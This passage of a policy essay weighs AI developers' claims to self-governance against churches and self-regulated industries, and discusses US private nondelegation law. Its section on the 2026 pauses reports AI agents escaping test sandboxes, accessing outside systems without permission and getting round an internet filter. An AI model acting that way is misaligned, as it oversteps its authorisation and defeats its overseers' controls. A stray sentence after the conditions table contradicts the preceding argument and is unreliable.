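In *Against Religious Institutionalism*, Schragger and Schwartzman deny that religious institutions have any special rights. In their view, any autonomy a church has comes only from its members' individual rights of conscience. In *Lost in Translation*, they add that people who call churches sovereign, special and singular face a dilemma when they try to translate a medieval idea into modern terms. Garnett quotes their main question of how a freedom that once belonged to a single Church can belong to many faiths without losing its claim to sovereignty, and he admits that the translation may fail.

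The argument from conscience handles some difficult cases better. If a church's freedom comes from its members, it is easier to explain why that freedom should not extend to harming people who never joined. The argument also fits *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to provide staff with insurance for certain contraceptives. The Court said that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the people who owned and controlled it. Garnett can fairly reply that a congregation often outlives everyone who founded it, and that individual conscience doesn't explain why the General Assembly could speak for Presbyterians in Louisville. But consent, which individuals give, explains most of that.

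In AI, the argument from conscience protects individuals more than companies. It supports an engineer who refuses to help with a reckless model release. A company can also invoke conscience when its owners and staff share a conviction, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon. But that conviction does not give the company the right to decide how much danger other people must accept.

*With Non-Interference Comes Responsibility*, a reply to Garnett in Law & Liberty, argues that the state did not create churches, universities or the press and should not treat them as existing on its terms. But it also describes the state as the one institution that at least tries to answer to everyone, and says that churches are sometimes beyond regulation but "never beyond criticism". Weinberger's *The Limits of Church Autonomy* reports that critics see no limiting principle in the church autonomy doctrine,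 and that judges agree it must have limits but have struggled to define them. It would be unwise to give AI companies a similar privilege before courts have settled its limits for churches.

### Are AI companies a kind of church?

Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, argues in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* that several overlapping movements around AI are religious by American legal standards. He mainly means effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and rationalists, a related community that grew up partly on the internet forum LessWrong. Both groups have considerably influenced AI companies.

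May applies a three-part test for religion from *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about transcendental meditation: whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. He says these movements have views on the fate of humanity and the nature of reality, and a set of canonical books. Many effective altruists also pledge a tenth of their income, like a tithe. He admits that outward signs are the hardest criterion for them to meet, and suggests that AI companies might serve as a kind of for-profit religious corporation. He also reports that Claudia Haupt and Margaret Hu, who write about the "separation of tech and state", liken technology firms to a religious establishment.

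May worries that members of one community staff the companies, run the conferences and advise the government, while the public takes them for neutral experts. It is useful to know who funds an expert and whom he agrees with. But where a belief comes from doesn't determine whether it is true, and outsiders can check many warnings about AI for themselves.

But if May is right and a developer community counts as a religion, it would have more freedom to choose its leaders and less chance of governing anyone else. In *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that let churches veto liquor licences for nearby premises, because a government may not hand its powers to a church. By the same reasoning, Congress could not let a religious community of AI developers decide which models its competitors may release. The comparison with religion is therefore least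 useful to developers who want binding authority over a whole industry.

### A church that endangers children

If a church teaches that the sick should rely on prayer alone, under *Watson* no court would rule on whether the teaching is true or whether the elders adopted it correctly, and under *Hosanna-Tabor* the church may choose who preaches it. But if a member's young daughter has diabetes, a court can order insulin for her, and prosecutors can charge her parents if she dies. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had let her nine-year-old niece offer religious magazines on the street, saying that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. Many American states exempt faith healing from parts of their child-neglect laws, but legislatures created those exemptions and can repeal them.

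The girl did not consent to the church's government and cannot leave it. People outside an AI company are in much the same position when the company decides whether a model is safe. Releasing a model is also much more like an outward physical act than a decision about doctrine. So even if developers had every right that churches have, the state could still regulate the activity that safety norms cover.

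The case is harder if a teacher at the church's school reports the family and the church dismisses her. The government warned in *Hosanna-Tabor* that the ministerial exception could protect churches that punish staff for reporting crimes. The church replied, according to Justia Verdict (2012), that the exception would not block criminal prosecutions for interfering with an investigation. Prosecutors could therefore act if the church obstructed them, but the teacher might have no discrimination claim if she counted as a minister. An AI company should not have this much freedom, because its safety staff are often the only people who know about a danger to outsiders. If a similar exception covered them, the company could dismiss whoever reported the danger.

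One important difference favours the developers. The church wants to give the girl less protection than the law requires, while an association that forbids its members to release models that fail a sandbox test wants to give the public more. An association needs much less justification for adding a restriction than for claiming an exemption, and it can hold its members to a promise whether or not it resembles a church. The resemblance matters when the association asks the government to accept its test in place of a public one, or when its extra restriction keeps a competitor out.

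### A laboratory with safety in its charter

A laboratory might have a charter that bars it from ever releasing a model that has failed an independent escape test, whatever the cost to its investors. It would resemble a church more than an ordinary company does, because it would have a purpose beyond profit and people would join knowing that purpose.

*Watson* suggests that the charter would give the laboratory firmer rules but less independence. When a donor had clearly dedicated property to a doctrine, the Court was willing to examine that doctrine and enforce the donor's terms, even against a large majority of the congregation. If the laboratory's founders put its models into a trust on equally clear terms, a court could stop later managers from releasing a model that had failed the test. The court would have to decide whether the test was independent and whether the model had failed it,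 so a laboratory that wants a binding mission has to let outsiders judge whether it has kept to that mission.

The wording also has to be definite. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. A judge would find it very hard to decide when a rival had come close or whose values were aligned. A ban on releasing models that fail a named test would be easier to enforce.

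An ordinary corporate charter is weaker than a trust, because directors and shareholders can usually amend it. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its public purpose against profit, so the people at risk cannot. Public officials can sometimes hold directors to that purpose instead. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. These commitments make the charter more credible, but they rely on the state.

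The laboratory still deserves some deference, particularly when it holds a model back. Refusing to release a model costs it money, so outsiders have good reason to think it believes the danger is real. A government department that wants a withheld model should therefore have to give strong reasons. But the laboratory stands to gain from declaring a model safe, and the charter gives outsiders little reason to take its word, so it should have to show its evidence when it wants to release one.

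### What would change the verdict

On present evidence, AI companies have little claim to the independence of churches, and practitioners have a modest claim to some of the independence of professions. Open-source projects can reasonably run their own affairs, but doing so gives them hardly any control over how people use their work.

The case for self-governance by AI practitioners could improve quite quickly. Expulsion would begin to matter if a licensing body struck off a safety officer for signing a careless evaluation and no developer would then employ her in that role. It would matter more if officers also refused to sign off on profitable models and developers then held those models back. Britain's experience suggests that who hears complaints matters too, since a board elected by the profession's members may go easy on them.

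Researchers could test whether officials are merely less informed. A public institute and the companies' own staff could examine the same unreleased models with the same access, write down what they expected to go wrong, and compare their predictions with what happened after release. If company staff did much better for several years, even against well-paid public testers, *Watson*'s argument about the more learned tribunal would have some force for AI. If the public testers did as well, developers would lose one of their main reasons for asking the government to defer to them.

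For companies, the most persuasive evidence would be a charter that held under pressure. For example, a laboratory's trustees might block a valuable release over the investors' objections, and a court might uphold their decision. That would show that at least one company could put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and would justify letting similar companies make more of their own rules. It would not justify giving them as much independence as a church has, because people who never joined would still bear most of the harm if the laboratory got its test wrong.

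## Whether self-governing groups restrain their members

Several industries have tried to police themselves, some for long enough that outsiders could measure the results. American chemical companies adopted a detailed safety code but punished nobody for breaking it. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Stockbrokers have their own regulator with legal powers, but in the 1990s its most powerful members had too much influence over it. AI developers have a much shorter record, which starts with promises to the White House in 2023 and includes several decisions in 2026 to stop work.

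### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose such environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe.

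Responsible Care had six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but let them choose their own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but in principle it could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody else had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

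In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could compare members with non-members because federal law makes American factories report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a trade association. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

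Large plants pollute more than small ones, and some chemicals are dirtier to make than others. To account for this, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry each year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They also weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

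When Responsible Care began, its members were dirtier than other companies in the same branches of the industry. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which could only use data from companies that joined or left after 1990, found no significant effect in either direction, so King and Lenox did not insist that the programme made its members worse. But none of their tests showed that it made them better. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in this period and improved faster after 1990 than before, but the members' rate of improvement did not increase.

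Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names adverse selection and moral hazard among the obstacles to industry self-regulation. Adverse selection occurs because dirty companies gain most from joining, since membership makes them look like the clean ones. Moral hazard occurs because they can then neglect the codes when nobody checks. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found problems of collective action in the programme he studied for an Australian research council.

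Members may have looked dirtier than other companies in this study because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study also covered only routine pollution, because accidents are too rare to show much about any one company. In two 2013 papers, the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants released about 16% more weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

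Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its plant and draw news coverage, while slightly higher emissions do it almost no harm. If so, a group without penalties can still help its members avoid disasters that would also hurt them. That is encouraging for AI, where safety norms are largely about preventing disasters, but such a group would not help with dangers that fall on other people instead of the developer.

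Responsible Care later got stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, two professors using public data helped bring about improvements that years of friendly meetings between companies had not.

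### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them.

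INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other utilities to each plant every year or two. The team spends a week or more watching people work, looking for bad habits as well as broken equipment, and then rates the plant. INPO does not publish the ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which its president showed them to the assembled chief executives, plant by plant. An executive whose plant had a poor rating had to sit among people he had known for years, who now saw him as a threat to their own companies.

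Poor ratings can also cost a utility money. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If the damages from an accident at one reactor exceed its liability insurance, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the operators of all the other reactors to contribute.

If shame and insurance premiums don't work, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

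The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO's inspectors had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the plant's owner that its senior management was at fault, and the owner's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure became very effective once the plant was shut and losing money.

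Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first decade. In 1980 the average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the early 1990s the figure was below two. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

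Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most were local monopolies, and state officials let them recover reasonable safety costs from customers. A utility that took a reactor offline for repairs did not lose its customers to another utility.

### What happened to the brokers' regulator

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz looked at dealers' quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and investors paid the difference. The dealers seemed to be colluding, at least tacitly.

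The SEC investigated and found in August 1996 that NASD had not properly investigated breaches or enforced some of its rules, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including one that required substantial representation of the public and other outsiders in its governance and another that protected an independent internal audit function.

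The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked, including compulsory membership, fines, expulsions and a federal supervisor. It still failed to restrain its members, because the dealers profited together from the misconduct and the victims were outsiders. Two academics using public data were the first to find the pattern. But the federal supervisor then forced a reform, which no one could have imposed on a purely private group.

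FINRA's recent record is hard to judge. It filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026), but its actions against small firms rose by 27%, to 103. Critics say FINRA is lax towards the industry and harsh on firms that can't afford to fight back. Fewer cases could also mean that brokers are behaving better. The Daily Upside cites research in which about 30% of the brokers FINRA had sanctioned were still working in the industry within two years, and the firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than other firms. The same research implies that about 70% left, so the penalties do seem to have an effect, though on too few people.

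On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry hold a majority on its board again. The board now has two more public governors than industry governors. Under the proposal, industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, leaving the public with between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. The industry could also hold majorities on committees including those for nominations and regulatory policy, and governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA has separately asked the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board.

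FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the 1996 case ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It says that more industry governors would bring more expertise and represent a wider range of firms, and that staff would still control enforcement decisions and the SEC would still oversee everything. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers still have an interest in mild and cheap regulation, which is a reason for a public majority whoever owns the stock exchange. Even a public majority would not guarantee that investors are protected. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, questions how well public governors protect them.

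The request matters for AI because Thomas and others designed an AI regulator with a board copied from FINRA's, where outsiders hold a majority. They should expect the industry to ask for a majority of the seats once enough time has passed since the scandal that justified giving it to outsiders.

The SEC has meanwhile moved to take work away from the self-regulators. On 20 November it proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself, a database of market trading that 29 self-regulatory bodies own jointly. The SEC thinks that having so many owners has made the database difficult to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Congress would pay for the SEC to use and operate it.

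### Conditions for success

King argues that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have a clear, impartial way to check who complies. He adds that they need a forum for changing the rules. Experience in the three industries suggests a slightly longer list of conditions.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | NASD before 1996 |
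|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 130 to 160 in the study | A few dozen utilities | Thousands of firms |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, insurance and the fear of closure | Hardly, since dealers gained together |
| Others can observe conduct | Emissions yes, use of the codes no | Yes, by inspection | Yes, but NASD did not look hard enough |
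| Penalties that hurt | None used | Shame, premiums and reports to the NRC | Available, but little used against powerful dealers |
| A public authority ready to act | Not one that enforced the codes | Yes | Yes, but late |

Three cases can't establish which condition matters most, particularly because INPO met all the conditions at once. But NASD's failure suggests that penalties have little effect when all the members would rather not use them. An assessment of an AI body should therefore ask who loses when a member misbehaves before it considers the body's formal powers.

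 judge an AI body by its formal powers before asking who loses when a member misbehaves.

### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

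The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company got a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

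These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but sensibly keeps the details secret could score low. Other scores are too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour or had promised what it was already doing. They recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as success and require companies to publish evidence that others can verify.

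The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for everybody else. Responsible Care's members, by contrast, started out dirtier than non-members. The scores don't show that membership in the Forum improved anyone's conduct, because its members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and four of them founded it in the same month that they made their promises.

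### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out in it the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

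The promise to publish a framework had a clear deadline, but many signatories missed it. By March 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. xAI had issued only a draft. It said it would finish a revised version within three months but took about six.

Companies that did publish could still fail to meet their commitments. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. Nothing further happened, because the commitments didn't assign anyone to decide who was right.

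### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most of its competitors by pledging, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

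Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the situation where such a promise matters most, when stopping would let a competitor get ahead. Its new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments the company signed in Seoul, which included a last-resort promise with no exception for a close race.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, though. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, less careful companies will build the same dangerous models. The published reports might also let outsiders see more than they could before. But this reasoning supports a rule that binds every developer, and it implies that one company won't keep its promise under strong competition.

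### The pauses of 2026

Later that year several developers did stop work because their models had got into other people's computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

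OpenAI's incident in July was the most serious. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations, and for several weeks it paused the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error.

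OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got round a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, until it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

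Supporters of self-governance can point out that no statute made OpenAI do any of this. Shelving a finished product costs money and helps competitors. A company that cared only about its image could have patched the model and released it on time. OpenAI also reported embarrassing facts about its own systems, which a purely cynical company would have tried to hide.

On the other hand, each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August without needing anyone else's approval, and had another escape just over three weeks later. The later incident may have had a different cause, but an independent body with power over the restart would at least have had to ask whether the problem extended beyond the first incident.

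The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose model breaks into other companies' computers risks lawsuits and loses customers, and in June the government had shown that it was willing to restrict models it considered dangerous. Like the chemical companies, developers may be fairly good at preventing accidents that hurt them too. The pauses are weaker evidence that developers would stop for a slower or less visible danger, such as a model that helps a few customers do serious harm, when a competitor is about to release something better.

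These pauses are evidence that a company can restrain itself, but not that developers restrain one another, because no group brought them about. No association told OpenAI to stop, and no competitor threatened to exclude it.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. That follows only if every developer reliably notices the dangers of its own systems in time, but OpenAI took several days to find out what its agents had done in July.

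### Embedded evaluators and the Frontier Model Forum

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, writing that "Dario is right", but did not promise to do the same.

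Evaluators who work inside a company could make its conduct much easier to observe. An outside tester usually sees a finished model for a short time, whereas an embedded evaluator could see a training run go wrong or notice that managers had ignored a warning. INPO's visiting engineers have a similar advantage, although they come from competing operators and their findings go to every chief executive in the industry. Embedded evaluators would have much less effect if they could report only to the host company. They would need to be free to tell other developers, a regulator or the public, and the company should not be able to remove them for doing so.

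The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to send such findings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on topics such as how to write a safety framework, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Like any association, it can set conditions for membership, but it has not claimed any power to inspect a member's models, fine a member or hold back a release. A company that left would lose very little. The Forum is still useful for sharing information, and it is largely why Wang and colleagues gave seven companies credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Its work is closer to the chemical association's workshops than to INPO's inspections.

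### The White House Accord

The broadest promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The accord first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four layers of control.

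1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
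4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but that the companies are committed to them either way.

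On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, according to CNA (2026), each company is to have its internal team and external auditor, and to announce a process for setting up its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It has committed only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

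The Accord is better than the 2023 commitments in some ways. It has deadlines, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. It also deals directly with the kind of failure that had just happened at three of the signatories. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company might ask its auditor to attack its sandbox for a month while another asks only for a review of its paperwork, and both could say they had kept the Accord. The published text doesn't require anyone to release the auditor's findings, and nothing happens to a company that ignores them.

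Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and that the Accord seemed to go in the opposite direction. This matters because the Accord relies on companies to police themselves, and the other industries did that best when they had someone to fear.

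### How AI developers compare

AI developers clearly meet one condition for successful self-regulation, being few in number. Six signatories can meet in one room and know one another's staff. The main gap is that Chinese developers and many publishers of open-weight models are not among the signatories.

AI developers share only some of the losses from one another's failures. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them, as nuclear operators feared would happen to them after Three Mile Island. But a smaller failure can help competitors, who pick up the failing company's customers. Developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' jointly owned insurer. They could create one that charged companies with weak controls more. It could not cover a catastrophe, but it would give each company a financial interest in how the others behave.

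Outsiders can read AI developers' safety frameworks and test their released models, but they can't see most training runs or how well a company guards its weights. Embedded evaluators and the Accord's auditors could provide this information within a year if they were free to report what they found.

AI developers' associations have almost no real penalties to impose. In the imagined case of the model that failed its sandbox test, the association can threaten to expel the member that wants to release it. If the association were like today's Frontier Model Forum, the member would probably accept expulsion and release the model. The threat would work only if expulsion also meant losing insurance or important customers, or led a regulator to step in.

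The threat from government is real but unpredictable. Officials restricted Anthropic's best models in June and lifted the restrictions within weeks. By September the president was telling AI companies to police themselves. INPO's members knew what the NRC could do to a badly run plant and roughly what would lead it to act, but AI developers can't predict what would lead the federal government to act or whether a phone call would persuade it to back down.

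Overall, AI developers look more like the chemical companies of the 1990s than the nuclear operators, but they could move closer to the nuclear model without waiting for Congress. The Accord's signatories already plan to meet regularly, and they could begin each meeting by sharing their auditors' findings. This would cost almost nothing, though such strong competitors may be reluctant to admit weaknesses to each other, and competition law may limit what they can agree to do to address those weaknesses.

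### What to look for in 2027

The Accord's deadlines are an easy test. A company can meet the December deadline by forming a team, hiring an auditor and announcing a process, and the January one by writing down minimum standards and holding a board committee meeting. Missing either would be a bad sign, but meeting both would show only that the companies can take steps that involve little sacrifice.

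The evidence that the Accord restrains its members would be much stronger if an auditor found a serious fault, the company delayed a release that its managers wanted to go ahead with, and the public could read why. If a company instead replaced an auditor after a critical report, or kept every report secret, the Accord would look like Responsible Care before outside verification. The next pause will also provide evidence. The 2026 pauses are so hard to interpret because the developers themselves decided when it was safe to resume, and a developer that left that decision to an independent evaluator would be giving up that power.

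Researchers will also need a comparison group. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions. From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents that large developers must report to it. But the summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so researchers won't be able to use it to check whether companies that signed the Accord have fewer escapes than those that didn't. Naming the developer in each report, after a delay if security required one, would fix this.

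The strongest evidence for self-governance would be a case in which several AI developers told another that its model was too dangerous to release, and the company held it back because it needed to keep its standing with them, even though a rival was already selling a similar one. Nuclear operators have sometimes had that kind of power over one another, but AI developers have not yet shown that they do.

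## How much independence the law leaves

If several AI developers pressed another to hold back a dangerous model, much as nuclear operators have sometimes pressed a badly run plant, they might break competition law. If Congress instead gave an industry body power over every developer, somebody would challenge the body as unconstitutional. A single company can keep its own safety norm, but the government may punish it for doing so, as it did Anthropic in 2026. Most of these disputes have arisen in the United States, so American law matters most.

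### May a private body bind developers?

An association can bind its own members by contract without any help from Congress, and a court will usually enforce the contract. The law is stricter when a statute makes other companies obey the association too. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless public officials keep control of how the body uses it.

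The doctrine's best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 Act let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, fix wages and hours for everyone else. The Supreme Court struck this down because it gave power to people whose interests "may be and often are adverse to the interests of others" in the same business. Aidan Gomez made much the same complaint about a safety "cartel" ninety years later. After the 1936 ruling, Congress passed a new law under which industry boards could only propose coal prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

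Later cases have mostly been about how much government control is enough, several of them in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected to the enforcement, because the Authority could investigate, search and fine people before any FTC official looked at the case. The appeals court in Cincinnati had already upheld the amended law, reasoning that the FTC had enough control because it could write rules restraining the Authority's investigators at any time.

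In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set what telecom companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who voted with the majority, doubted that private nondelegation was a separate doctrine. Three days later the Court vacated the appeals courts' horseracing decisions and told them to reconsider in light of the new ruling. The Court did not say how closely an agency must watch a private body that punishes people, a question it had not needed to decide in *Consumers' Research*.

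*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* deals with punishment. FINRA wanted to expel a Utah brokerage called Alpine in an expedited proceeding. The expulsion would have taken effect at once and probably put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that expelling Alpine before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. The court let FINRA continue its hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

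An SRO for AI could probably survive a challenge under these cases if it followed Thomas's design, in which the supervisor approves every rule and handles the most serious penalties. More independent designs are at greater risk. The electricity grid's supervisor, for example, can send back a draft standard but cannot rewrite it, and an AI body built that way would look legally doubtful under the New Orleans court's 2022 reasoning. *Alpine* also complicates emergency orders, because a developer whose only important model is under an SRO's stop order could argue that it will go bankrupt before the supervisor hears its appeal. The simplest solution is for a government official to sign each emergency order within hours, on the SRO's advice.

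The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, thinks no such repair is possible. Writing for the foundation, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is itself unconstitutional, so it cannot be copied for AI. He relies on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint the officers who exercise federal power, in many cases with the Senate's consent. FINRA examines firms, writes rules and enforces securities law, but none of its staff are appointed this way. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in the summer of 2026.

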